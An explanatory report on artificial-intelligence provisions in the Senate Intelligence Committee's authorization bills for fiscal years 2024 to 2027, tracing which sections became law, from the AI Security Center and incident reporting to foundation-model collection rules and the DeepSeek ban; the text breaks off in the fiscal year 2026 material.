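# Artificial intelligence in the Senate's Intelligence Authorization Acts, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

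## How the annual intelligence bill is written and becomes law

The Intelligence Authorization Act is the yearly law in which the US Congress authorizes spending on intelligence and sets rules for the intelligence community. This community consists of 18 government organizations, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Since 2023, the Senate's bills have included a growing number of provisions on artificial intelligence. Some set rules for how the agencies buy and use AI systems. Others concern the protection of American models and research from theft, or the AI Security Center, which the NSA set up in 2023 to protect AI systems from foreign adversaries. Most of the instructions go to the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence community.

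Each year's law begins as a committee bill, the text that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approves before it negotiates with the House of Representatives. The enacted text, the version that becomes law, can differ a good deal from the committee bill. Each bill covers a fiscal year, which starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

### The committee and its leaders

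The Senate created the Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 May 1976, when it agreed to Senate Resolution 400 by 72 votes to 22. Similar proposals had circulated since the mid-1950s, according to Kaiser's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1978). *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, a page from Senator Carl Levin's office, recounts that the Senate acted after a special investigation, the Church Committee, documented abuses and illegal acts by US officials at home and abroad. The new committee received the job of overseeing the intelligence agencies and the power to authorize their budgets.

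In the resolution, the Senate reserved eight of the original fifteen seats for members of four other committees (Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary) and split those eight evenly between the parties. Under the rules in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the remaining seats give the majority a margin of one. Seventeen senators vote on the committee today, nine from the majority and eight from the minority, so a chairman who loses one vote on his own side needs one from the minority.

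The committee's senior minority member is called the vice chairman, and the chairman and vice chairman put forward the draft bill together. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was chairman through 2024 and led the bills for fiscal years 2024 and 2025 with Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, as vice chairman. In January 2025 Republicans took control of the Senate, and Rubio left it to become Secretary of State. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, became chairman, Warner became vice chairman, and they led the bills for fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

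### Authorizing is not appropriating

The Constitution requires an appropriation made by law before money can leave the Treasury. An appropriations act supplies that money. An authorization act gives agencies legal permission for their activities, sets the spending level Congress approves, and attaches conditions. Congress has usually assigned authorizations and appropriations to separate committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*.

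Intelligence agencies can operate without an annual authorization act, and have done so for years at a time. Congress enacted none between December 2004 and October 2010, Grimmett (2012) noted in his edition of the report, and the 2010 act became law after the fiscal year it covered had ended. The National Security Act requires specific authorization for intelligence activities, but Congress met that requirement with one-sentence catch-all provisions in the defense appropriations acts. Some observers thought this shortcut had weakened congressional oversight, Best (2010) reported in an earlier edition. The yearly bill is useful to the committee mostly for the instructions it carries, including the AI provisions.

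### From draft to committee vote

On 15 July 2025, for example, the committee met behind closed doors to mark up the bill for fiscal year 2026. In a markup, members amend a draft and vote on it. The committee used the chairman's and vice chairman's bill, with its classified annex, as the base text. Provisions the two leaders have already agreed on start with an advantage, because another senator needs a majority to remove them.

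The committee then adopted thirty-five amendments together by voice vote, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Five of them, all offered by Warner, dealt with AI. Disputed amendments went to a roll call. One by Cotton, to keep certain foreign nationals out of the National Laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, passed by 9 votes to 8. Two by Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, failed by 8 votes to 9. The committee approved the amended bill by 15 votes to 2.

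The committee report followed on 29 July. Such reports explain each section of the bill, usually in a sentence or two, record the votes and print the views of dissenting members. In a part headed "Committee Comments and Direction", the committee gives the agencies orders that need not appear in the bill. Senate rules also call for a cost estimate. The committee declared one "impractical" because the operations are secret. It asked the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of the unclassified provisions only.

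The classified annex, the secret part of the report, contains the Schedule of Authorizations, which lists the sums for each activity. The President and the appropriations committees of both houses receive it, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. The annex can also give agencies instructions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which has long followed government secrecy, the annex for fiscal year 2015 required five agencies, including the CIA and NSA, to supply plans for adopting a shared computing system. The committee occasionally discloses some of the contents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) states that its annex ordered a strategy for protecting personnel and raised the budgets of several research efforts on directed-energy technology and sensors, but it does not give the amounts.

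The committee publishes very little about amendments to the classified annex. In July 2025 it rejected one by Wyden, 5 to 12, and published the vote count but not the amendment's subject. In 2023 it adopted nine annex amendments as a group, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) records only how many there were.

The public record has also become less detailed recently. For the first three bills, the committee listed the amendments in each block with their authors and subjects. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records only that members adopted twenty-two amendments to the base text, which makes it much harder to trace a provision in that bill to the senator who wanted it.

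### Negotiation and passage

In recent years the intelligence bill has become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which covers military policy and spending. Congress passes that act every year, so adding a bill to it is a dependable way to enact legislation that might otherwise wait indefinitely for floor time. On 9 October 2025 the Senate passed its defense bill with the intelligence bill included, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Senate Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025).

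The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote its own bill, H.R. 5167, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, and had to agree on a single version with the Senate committee. The House passed the agreed version in the second week of December and the Senate on 17 December, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Cotton Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The President signed it the next day, eleven weeks into the fiscal year it covers. It is now Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

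Three things can happen to a committee provision in these talks:

- It survives, often with changed wording and always with a new number. Section 608 of the committee bill, on how the agencies develop and use AI, corresponds to section 6602 of the enacted text.
- It disappears. The committee bill had a section on cybersecurity terms in the agencies' telecommunications contracts, and the enacted text has no counterpart. Warner said in December that he was disappointed to have reached no agreement on a telecom security provision.
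- It drops to a lower legal rank. The committee bill would have required, by statute, a report on the staff of the Director's Initiatives Group, a team under the Director of National Intelligence. The negotiators turned this into a request for a briefing, outside the law itself.

That request is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which the House and Senate committees wrote jointly to accompany the final text.

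### What binds the agencies

The enacted text is law, and the agencies must obey it, though they do not always do so promptly. The 2025 act ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later, the two committees complained in their explanatory statement that the group did not exist and that the intelligence community had not responded to repeated inquiries. They set a new deadline of 30 days.

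The classified spending schedule is also law. Section 6102 of the 2026 act sets the authorized amounts at those listed in the schedule, which gives it the same legal status as the printed act, although the public cannot read it. The binding version is the one the two committees negotiated. Their final annex also replaces the classified directions that each committee had written earlier for the programs in the schedule.

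Directions in the committee reports have less legal force than the text of the act. The explanatory statement directs the executive branch to comply with all the directions in both the Senate and the House report. The act gives that statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, the formal body in which the two houses reconcile their bills. Such a statement guides how officials carry out a law, but Congress does not enact it as law. Agencies normally follow the directions anyway, because within months they will be asking the same committees for money and legal authority.

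The statute alone is therefore an incomplete guide to what the agencies have to do about AI. A direction from a July report can remain in force after December even if the enacted text doesn't mention its subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence seems to make use of this. Its 2027 report includes, as directions, several demands that are also sections of its bill, including a ban on certain prediction-market bets by people with security clearances and an intelligence assessment before the export of advanced AI technology. If the negotiators strike one of these sections, the matching direction may still stand.

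### Votes, budget requests and the missing AI figures

Committee support for the bills has slipped from unanimous, for reasons specific to each year. The table lists the votes and the funding requests for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two budgets that pay for US intelligence.

| Fiscal year | Chairman and vice chairman | Committee vote | Request for the National Intelligence Program |
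|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Warner, Rubio | 17–0 (14 June 2023) | $72.4 billion |
| 2025 | Warner, Rubio | 17–0 (22 May 2024) | $73.4 billion |
| 2026 | Cotton, Warner | 15–2 (15 July 2025) | $81.9 billion |
| 2027 | Cotton, Warner | 14–3 (20 May 2026) | $81.9 billion |

The identical figures in the last two rows look like a copying error, but they are correct. The Director's office announced the 2027 amount on 21 April 2026, in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and it matches the request of the year before. (The printed roll call for the 2026 bill does contain a slip. It includes an aye from Senator Casey, who had left the Senate that January. Without him the ayes come to fifteen.)

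Total intelligence spending can change even when the request for the National Intelligence Program is flat. That program covers work for policymakers and for several agencies at once. A separate Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations, and some projects draw on both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The military request for 2026 was $33.6 billion. It rose to $50.0 billion for 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

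The amount Congress appropriates can differ from the request. For fiscal year 2024 Congress appropriated $76.5 billion to the National Intelligence Program, about $4 billion more than the request. For 2025 it appropriated $73.3 billion, including supplemental funds (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025), which was just under the request.

Even these totals are public only because Congress required their release. The 9/11 Commission had recommended declassifying the intelligence budget, and a 2007 law made the Director publish the appropriated total after each fiscal year, as ODNI's *IC Budget* explains. The first public figure for a budget request came in February 2011.

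Little about intelligence spending is public beyond the totals. The funding titles of the 2026 act list two sums: $678,853,000, plus a classified amount, for the account that supports the Director's coordinating work, and $514,000,000 for the CIA's retirement fund. The act also bars the President from publishing the spending schedule, with narrow exceptions such as the overall total.

Spending on AI falls entirely within the secret part. An outside reader can see that Congress has given the AI Security Center a new task, but not whether it provided any money for the work. The reader also can't tell whether the agencies' AI budgets grew between 2024 and 2027, or by how much. The committees could also pay for a large AI program through the annex without mentioning it in the public bill.

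## The bills for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, under Warner and Rubio

Warner and Rubio's bill for fiscal year 2024 had three short sections on AI in its technology title. The AI proposals in their bill for fiscal year 2025 were much more ambitious, but few became law. That bill would have given outside researchers a place to test AI systems with the NSA, started a public database of AI incidents, and set penalties for people who defeat the labels that identify deepfakes.

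### Fiscal year 2024

Section 514 dealt with the agencies' own use of AI. The 2023 intelligence act already contained an AI provision, section 6702. Section 514 amended it so that the Director of National Intelligence had to set policies for how the agencies acquire, adopt, develop, use, coordinate and maintain AI, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the bill. (The committee's website lists that report under S. 4443, which is the number of the next year's bill. The 2024 bill was S. 2103.)

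This became section 7513 of the enacted text, Division G of the defense act for fiscal year 2024. The core duty remained, and the same six activities appear in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334m*, which reproduces the provision as it stands in the US Code. The Director must also review the policies periodically, and the policies must cover the data and computing environments that AI systems depend on.

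Much of the practical detail concerns products from outside suppliers. The entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7513* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists guidelines for tracking what a system depends on, documentation of purchased capabilities and of training data, and guidance on using models that someone else trained. Without such documentation, an agency that buys a finished model has few ways to find out what went into it.

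The enacted text had a further AI section. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 7510*, the Director had to consider whether existing directives gave staff enough guidance on documenting and disclosing AI tools in intelligence products. The Director then had to either justify to Congress why the guidance was sufficient or provide a plan and timeline for updating the directives. The technology title of the Senate committee's bill had no such section, so it may have come from the House.

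The 2023 act required a yearly assessment of China's economic and technological strategy and progress. Section 511 expanded that assessment to cover AI, biotechnology and next-generation energy, but imposed no new limits.

Section 515 directed the President to develop a strategy to help companies, commercial users and independent researchers report information security risks from AI systems to the government. The Senate passed the bill on 27 July 2023 as Division M of its defense bill, according to the text on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's website. The committee proposed a stronger version of the reporting channel a year later, which suggests that section 515 was dropped in negotiations with the House.

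### Fiscal year 2025: reporting threats and incidents

The stronger version was section 504 of S. 4443. The leaders of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence filed the bill again in July 2024, as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, and that text gave the President 180 days to issue actual procedures. Sellers of computing power, AI developers, their business customers and independent researchers could have used them to report:

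- the use of AI to write or improve malicious software;
- signs that someone had compromised an AI system, its training data or another part of its supply chain;
- the use of AI to design or acquire dangerous biological agents;
- suspected foreign influence campaigns that relied on AI;
- any other unlawful activity that AI made easier or that targeted an AI system.

Reporting by companies would have been voluntary, and agencies would in turn have briefed them about foreign exploitation of their systems. The President would also have had to tell Congress which agency would lead outreach on each subject. This may have been the most useful provision, because a company that finds a customer using its model to design a toxin otherwise has to guess whom to call.

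Section 510 would have given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 180 days to start adapting two public catalogs of software flaws to AI, and to work out separate procedures for weaknesses that didn't fit. Security staff use these catalogs to keep up with flaws. NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database, and CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Program, which classifies publicly known flaws. Flaws in conventional software are usually coding mistakes that the vendor can patch, but an attacker can exploit an AI system without any such mistake, by poisoning the data it learns from or crafting an input that it misreads.

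The section would also have required NIST to open a public database of AI incidents within a year, using voluntary reports and information that was already public. It distinguished security incidents, which make it easier for outsiders to manipulate a system or extract information about it, from safety incidents, which raise the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment. Both definitions covered events that only increase a risk, so near-misses would have counted. NIST would have decided which reports were serious enough to include. It would have given priority to incidents that involved critical infrastructure or widely used systems, or that could be catastrophic.

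Most of this text came from an earlier bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced on 1 May 2024, three weeks before the committee voted. Section 510 reproduces sections 3 and 4 of that bill almost word for word, and section 505, on the AI Security Center, reproduces section 5. Section 510 makes small changes, omitting an instruction to avoid duplicating the reporting rules in a 2022 law on cyber incidents and adding the two foreign affairs committees to the recipients of one report.

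Warner and Tillis (2024) argued in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a one-page explanation of their bill, that incident reporting had strengthened safety cultures in industries such as aviation. They added that records of near-misses help organizations spot trends and prevent future failures. Their bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Warner also copied it into the intelligence bill, which gave it a second route to passage, through a committee he chaired.

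### Penalties for defeating provenance marks

Section 511 of the 2025 bill would have applied directly to private citizens. It protected the technical measures, such as watermarks and embedded data, that show where a piece of AI-generated or AI-altered media came from and how it has changed. The bill banned three kinds of conduct:

- helping to subvert such a measure by generating false information about a piece of content's authenticity, with the intent or substantial likelihood of deceiving someone;
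- distributing manipulated media with knowingly false information about its authenticity, for financial benefit;
- making or offering tools whose main purpose is to remove or disable these measures.

The Attorney General could sue violators. Damages ran from $200 to $2,500 for each act or device, or from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. A court could triple the damages for a repeat offense within three years.

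Warner offered the section as an amendment, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence adopted it by voice vote. Two Democrats recorded reservations in the committee's report. Wyden pointed out that the section was modeled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. He argued that the bans in that law had "chilled legitimate cybersecurity research" and that extending the approach to AI media raised First Amendment questions that needed a public debate. He also objected that intelligence agencies, police and their contractors would be free to use unlabeled deepfakes.

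The text partly supports Wyden's worry about research. It exempts universities from most of the bans and allows reverse engineering for compatibility, but it does not exempt independent security researchers. Much of the risk to them would have depended on how courts read the requirements about deception.

Martin Heinrich of New Mexico supported the amendment but wanted most of the responsibility to fall on social media platforms and other distributors, which handle content in bulk, rather than on individual users who remove a label.

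### What happened to the three sections

Sections 504, 510 and 511 have no counterparts in Division F of the 2025 defense act, where the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's bill ended up. According to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), observers had expected the defense act to be the last vehicle for AI legislation in that Congress, and the negotiators also left many AI bills out of it.

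Jurisdiction was probably one obstacle. Section 510 imposed requirements on NIST and CISA, which are not intelligence agencies and answer mainly to other committees. Section 511 gave the Attorney General a national enforcement power. The provisions that survived are much more closely tied to the intelligence community's own work.

A modest AI measure on staff exchanges also survived. The agencies can lend employees to private companies and borrow theirs. Section 508 of the committee bill, enacted as section 6506, put AI on a list of fields the exchanges should focus on and raised the maximum stay from three years to five. The negotiators barred borrowed employees from seeing trade secrets that would be valuable to their home company, and dropped a provision letting the Director hire such people without using up a staff position.

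### The AI Security Center becomes law

The NSA created the AI Security Center in September 2023, before any statute required it. The agency placed it within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. GeneOnline, a biotechnology news site that covered the bill, reported that the AI Security Center published its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems, in 2024.

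Section 505 of the committee bill would have given the Center a basis in statute and a research test-bed, a secure environment where researchers from companies and universities could study the security of AI systems at a subsidized price. Outside researchers can usually reach a commercial model only through the interface that customers use, which limits what they can learn about its weaknesses. In the test-bed, developers who agreed to take part would have supplied the proprietary models themselves.

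AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) sets out the test-bed's terms of use. The NSA could restrict what researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developers' proprietary information. Other federal agencies could use the test-bed if they covered the cost. The NSA's director could offer incentives in government contracts to get companies to take part. The director was to draw as far as possible on resources provided under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which would have made the test-bed partly dependent on a policy that a later president could revoke.

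The enacted text, section 6504, is much shorter.

| Subject | Committee bill, section 505 | Enacted text, section 6504 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Within 90 days, in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Unchanged |
| Research test-bed | Subsidized, for company and academic researchers | Removed |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary, with possible contract incentives | Removed |
| Guidance against counter-AI techniques | Included | Unchanged |
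| Secure adoption of AI by managers of national security systems and by defense suppliers | Included | Unchanged |
| Coordination with NIST's AI Safety Institute | Included | Removed |
| Other functions the NSA's director considers appropriate | Included | Unchanged |
| Closing the Center | No rule | Not for three years, and only after a report to Congress |

The definition of counter-AI techniques remained unchanged. It covers methods of extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or of learning how to manipulate the system, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. This seems broad enough to include model extraction, in which someone queries a model many times and trains another model on the answers.

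The negotiators removed everything that served outside researchers. The two named functions that remain serve the government and its suppliers. The NSA's director could still build a test-bed under the clause on other functions, but is not required to. The committee returned to the idea in its next two bills.

The rule on closing the Center was new. The NSA had set up the Center on its own and could have closed it the same way. Now it cannot close the Center before December 2027. At least six months before a closure, the director must send the intelligence committees a report that explains the reasons, including the Center's effectiveness and the competing demands on resources. Section 6504 sets no minimum for staff or budget, so a director could still let the Center shrink without telling Congress.

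### Foreign researchers at the National Laboratories

The two bills also tried to protect American research at the Department of Energy's National Laboratories from foreign intelligence collection. These provisions don't mention AI, but they are relevant to it because the laboratories do advanced research in many fields, including technologies with both military and commercial uses. According to the findings in S. 4443 (U.S. Senate, 2024), about 40,000 foreign citizens received access to the laboratories' premises, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

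The committee's first approach was to vet laboratory visitors. Section 309 of the 2024 bill required the Energy Department's counterintelligence office to screen visitors from sensitive countries and recommend whether a laboratory should admit each one. Under the less strict section 435 of the 2025 bill, the office would set a policy for assessing the risk and advise the laboratory when a visitor raised concerns. The laboratory could ignore the advice, but Congress would receive a quarterly count of how often laboratories did so.

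Section 436, which began as an amendment by Rubio, went much further. It barred the laboratories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and cut off those who already had access. U.S. lawful permanent residents were exempt. The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban for an individual after consulting counterintelligence officials and certifying in writing that the benefits to the country outweighed the risks. Each waiver had to be reported to six congressional committees within 30 days. The ban would have affected thousands of Chinese and Russian citizens, and its severity in practice would have depended on the waiver process.

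The enacted text does not include the ban. Its section 6432 follows section 435, with some changes. It covers four countries, leaving out Cuba. The counterintelligence office must consult the Energy Department official who oversees the laboratory when it writes its policy, and it no longer has to identify which research a particular visitor would put at risk. The section still requires a quarterly count of ignored advice, but the Secretary of Energy now submits it. A laboratory can therefore still admit a Chinese or Russian scientist against the office's advice, as long as it screens the person first and the decision is included in the count sent to Congress.

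### How Warner and Rubio presented the bills

Neither Warner nor Rubio mentioned AI when the committee approved the 2024 bill. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the FY24 Intelligence Authorization Act* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2023) quotes Warner on "technological and economic competition with China", classification reform and security clearances. It quotes Rubio as saying that China and Russia were "colluding" and that the intelligence community "must rapidly adapt and work aggressively". AI came up only in the background list below their statements, in one item about China's attempts to dominate AI supply chains and another about the Director's new policies for the agencies.

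In his statement on the next year's bill, for fiscal year 2025, Warner himself named AI among the fields that foreign adversaries want to dominate, ExecutiveGov reported. Rubio's contributions to the committee's record that year were about other subjects. The five amendments he offered on his own dealt with the laboratories, terrorist groups and the display of flags. The additional views he signed with two Republican colleagues opposed new job protections for intelligence employees.

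After Congress passed the final version in December 2024, Warner praised the resources it provided to counter cyber and AI threats and singled out the AI Security Center's role in advancing AI security research, according to MLex's *Senator Warner lauds US funding to fight cyber, AI threats* (2024). But the negotiators had cut the test-bed, so the enacted text does not list research among the Center's functions. It also specifies no sum for the Center.

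## The bill for fiscal year 2026, under Cotton and Warner

The committee bill for fiscal year 2026, S. 2342, had six sections on AI and emerging technologies. Three became law, two of them in a much weaker form, and negotiators dropped the other three. The House supplied the two provisions aimed most directly at foreign adversaries: security guidance against the theft of AI technology, and a ban on using the Chinese AI application DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

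Most of the Senate's AI text came from Warner, by then vice chairman. Five of his amendments became sections 607 to 611, and one by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became section 612. The committee adopted all six by voice vote as part of a large package of amendments, so there is no record of how each senator voted on them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) also lists eighteen amendments in that package that Cotton offered alone, and none of their descriptions mentions AI.

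### A second attempt at the test-bed

Section 607 would have restored the research test-bed that negotiators had cut from the 2025 act, on nearly the same terms but with different resources. The 2025 version relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The new version would instead have required the NSA's director to work with the Secretary of Energy and use infrastructure associated with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers computing power and data (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). The committee's report describes the aim as partnerships with "frontier AI firms", the developers of the most capable models, but the bill would have let any willing vendor take part.

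### Rules for buying and sharing AI

On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued policies on how civilian agencies buy AI. The committee's report describes section 608 as applying those policies to the intelligence community. The section doesn't cite the policies but lists its own requirements.

The bill would have required every agency to include contract terms barring vendors from using the agency's data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency head's express permission. Agencies would also have had to keep sufficient rights to their data and any improvements in it, and to consider limiting what vendors could reuse in products for foreign governments.

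Other requirements addressed cost and dependence on a single supplier. The intelligence community's Chief Information Officer would have supplied sample contract terms to prevent "vendor lock-in", where a customer can't switch suppliers without great expense. That official would also have had a year to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse. Each agency's chief AI officer would then have adopted a policy to promote sharing custom-made code, including models and their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. For example, one agency could have used a translation model that another had already paid for.

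Section 608 would also have required agencies to record where an AI system's training data came from, test the system in real-world conditions and set criteria for retraining or retiring it. Agencies would have had to check that developers were not training directly on the test data, which can make a model look better than it is.

### High-impact AI and publicly available models

Section 609 covered high-impact AI, meaning uses that federal policy subjects to extra safeguards because their output strongly affects rights, safety or similar interests. It would have given the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to issue guidance so that all the agencies interpreted the definition consistently. Each agency would then have been required to keep a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, with details of the systems, and send it to the intelligence committees.

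The Director would also have set minimum standards requiring an agency to document a system's advantages, risks, costs and oversight arrangements before deploying it. Staff not involved in developing or buying the system would have tested it, although they could have worked for the same agency. The agency would have monitored the system, compared its cost with that of human-led alternatives, and stopped using it if it no longer performed as expected. The standards would also have covered whistleblower protections, training and human oversight.

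The committee described these requirements as consistent with OMB's guidelines and with National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security. Much of the section's value would therefore have been in making the requirements harder to undo, because repealing a statute, unlike revoking a presidential memorandum, takes an act of Congress.

The committee wanted publicly available models to be under the same oversight as the commercial models the agencies use. Section 610 would have applied the Director's existing AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies used for an intelligence purpose and hosted in classified environments. A model had to meet both conditions, so the section would not have covered a public chatbot that an analyst opened in a web browser.

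The section also called for common tests of how well models perform tasks such as targeting, machine translation and object recognition. It would have set a higher standard for high-impact uses, including any task whose output could serve, directly or indirectly, as "an input for a lethal application".

### Section 611 and the meaning of "collection"

Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, restricts how agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans, as do the guidelines the Attorney General approves under it. Section 611 tried to reduce a difficulty that these rules raise with AI models.

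Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a commercial AI model to study a foreign shipping company. The developer trained the model on a large sample of the web, including pages about Americans with no connection to the company. If using the model counted as collecting its training data, the analyst's agency would need an authorized purpose for holding the information about those Americans. It would also have to decide what it could keep, delete the rest and limit access to what it kept.

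An agency can remove an American's information from a folder of documents, but probably not from a model. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, points out that the rules assume information comes in separate units that staff can tag, search and delete. Training turns the data into statistical weights, leaving no record of a particular American to remove. In practice, the agency might have to give up the model.

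In November 2024 the Intelligence Community issued interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. According to *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, a summary of the document, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or accesses it in a way the public can't. Acquiring a model does not in itself count as collecting its training data. Whether the agency has collected that data depends on what it is able to do.

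But the agency might still hesitate to examine the training data before buying, in case the examination itself counted as collection. The safest course for its lawyers would then be to know as little as possible about the model. Section 611 addressed this problem in three ways:

- It stated, as the sense of Congress, that evaluating the training data, labeling methods and weights of a system under consideration is not collection. Such a statement expresses an opinion and has no binding force.
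- It required new guidance telling agencies to request, or lawfully gather by other means, information about a model's training data and labeling. They would use the answers to decide what safeguards the model needed.
- It required guidance telling agencies to avoid, as far as practicable, publicly available models "found to contain information obtained unlawfully by a model vendor". The section did not specify who would make that finding.

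In the example, the agency's buyers would have asked the developer where the web pages came from and what personal information they contained. The buyers could then have approved the model with restrictions, perhaps on questions about named Americans. The section would not have settled how to treat an answer that contained private facts about an American.

In its report, the committee gives section 611 a broader meaning, writing that evaluation of training data "should not be a determinative factor" in whether *use* of a model is collection. On that reading, the web pages about Americans would not by themselves make the analyst's work collection. But the bill's wording covers only the evaluation of systems an agency is considering, and a court or agency lawyer would normally start from that wording.

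No provision on collection reached the enacted text, so the executive branch still decides the matter. *SI Ethics*, a page on the intelligence community's website that uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, still lists the guidance on foundation models as interim.

### Section 612 and the two votes against the bill

Young's section 612 gave the Director 60 days to develop a strategy for coordinating intelligence on critical and emerging technologies. The strategy also had to cover sharing that intelligence with federal departments responsible for areas such as research, public health and export controls. An official deciding whether to block the sale of an advanced chip, for example, may need to know what the intelligence agencies have learned about the buyer.

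Wyden and Heinrich cast the two votes against the bill. Heinrich added no separate views to the report. Wyden called the bill "a significant step backward for congressional oversight". He objected that it ended Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and of the Director's office, left out a requirement for agencies to explain certain firings, and extended a cybersecurity law that he thought protected personal information poorly. He did not mention AI, but he also had "serious concerns" about classified matters, which he could not describe in public.

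### What became law

Congress put the AI provisions in sections 6601 to 6604 of Public Law 119-60, the defense act for fiscal year 2026, and the technology-sharing strategy in section 6623.

| Committee bill | Enacted text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 607, research test-bed | None | Removed |
| 608, buying and sharing AI | 6602 | Sharing survived; binding contract protections did not |
| 609, high-impact AI | None | Removed |
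| 610, publicly available models | 6603 | Oversight survived; higher standard for lethal uses did not |
| 611, foundation models and "collection" | None | Removed |
| 612, strategy on emerging technologies | 6623 | Survived, limited to foreign intelligence |

The most important loss in section 6602 is the requirement that contracts ban the use of agency data to train commercial products. An agency can still negotiate such a ban. The Chief Information Officer must still supply model terms on data rights and competition, but agency heads only have to consider them. The detailed evaluation duties shrank to a general instruction to track performance, "including efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". The list doesn't specify what an agency must test or record.

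Section 6603 is slightly broader than the committee's version in that it covers publicly available models in classified environments whether or not an agency uses them for an intelligence purpose, so it should also apply to a model that handles administrative work. The testing rules are weaker. Tests must be "in proportion to risk", but the negotiators removed targeting from the listed tasks and dropped the higher standard for high-impact uses. They also specified that the section gives intelligence officials no authority to make a vendor alter a model to favor a viewpoint.

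None of the eight directions to agencies in the committee's July report concerns AI, so none could substitute for the three lost sections.

### Guidance against the theft of AI

Section 6601 gives the AI Security Center a third named function, in addition to the two it received in the 2025 act: developing security guidance to defend AI technologies from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The NSA's director must identify:

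- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on the particular difficulties of protecting it from theft or sabotage;
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help an adversary make progress in AI, or let it compromise American systems;
- strategies for detecting cyber threats, responding to them and recovering.

This is a reduced version of the "AI Security Playbook" in section 411 of the House bill, H.R. 5167. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence focused on the most dangerous systems, such as those that match or exceed human experts in biological weapons, offensive hacking or self-improvement. Its definition of theft covered taking model weights or core algorithmic insights by methods ranging from insider threats to the exploitation of public interfaces, which could include model extraction.

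The House committee also wanted the NSA to consider when security needs would require substantial government involvement in developing highly advanced AI. The playbook would have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a secure government environment, including how to vet staff and protect model weights. The House bill specified that this analysis would not authorize any regulation. The enacted text omits the analysis.

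Section 6601 also omits the House bill's timetable, under which the NSA would have sent Congress a progress report after 180 days and a final report within a year, with a version for the public. The section requires the NSA to publish the guidance but sets no date. The director may also choose the audience and issue the guidance in classified form, so a small AI company might never see the most useful parts.

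The House bill required the NSA to engage with leading developers through interviews, roundtables and visits to their facilities. The enacted text makes collaboration optional, but it lets the director provide computing resources to outside partners for work on AI safety and security, which might support a small version of the test-bed.

### The DeepSeek ban

Section 6604 also began in the House bill, as section 405. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to develop standards for removing the DeepSeek application, and any successor application or service, from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The standards also cover systems that contractors and others operate for the agencies. The Director had 60 days to write the first version of the standards.

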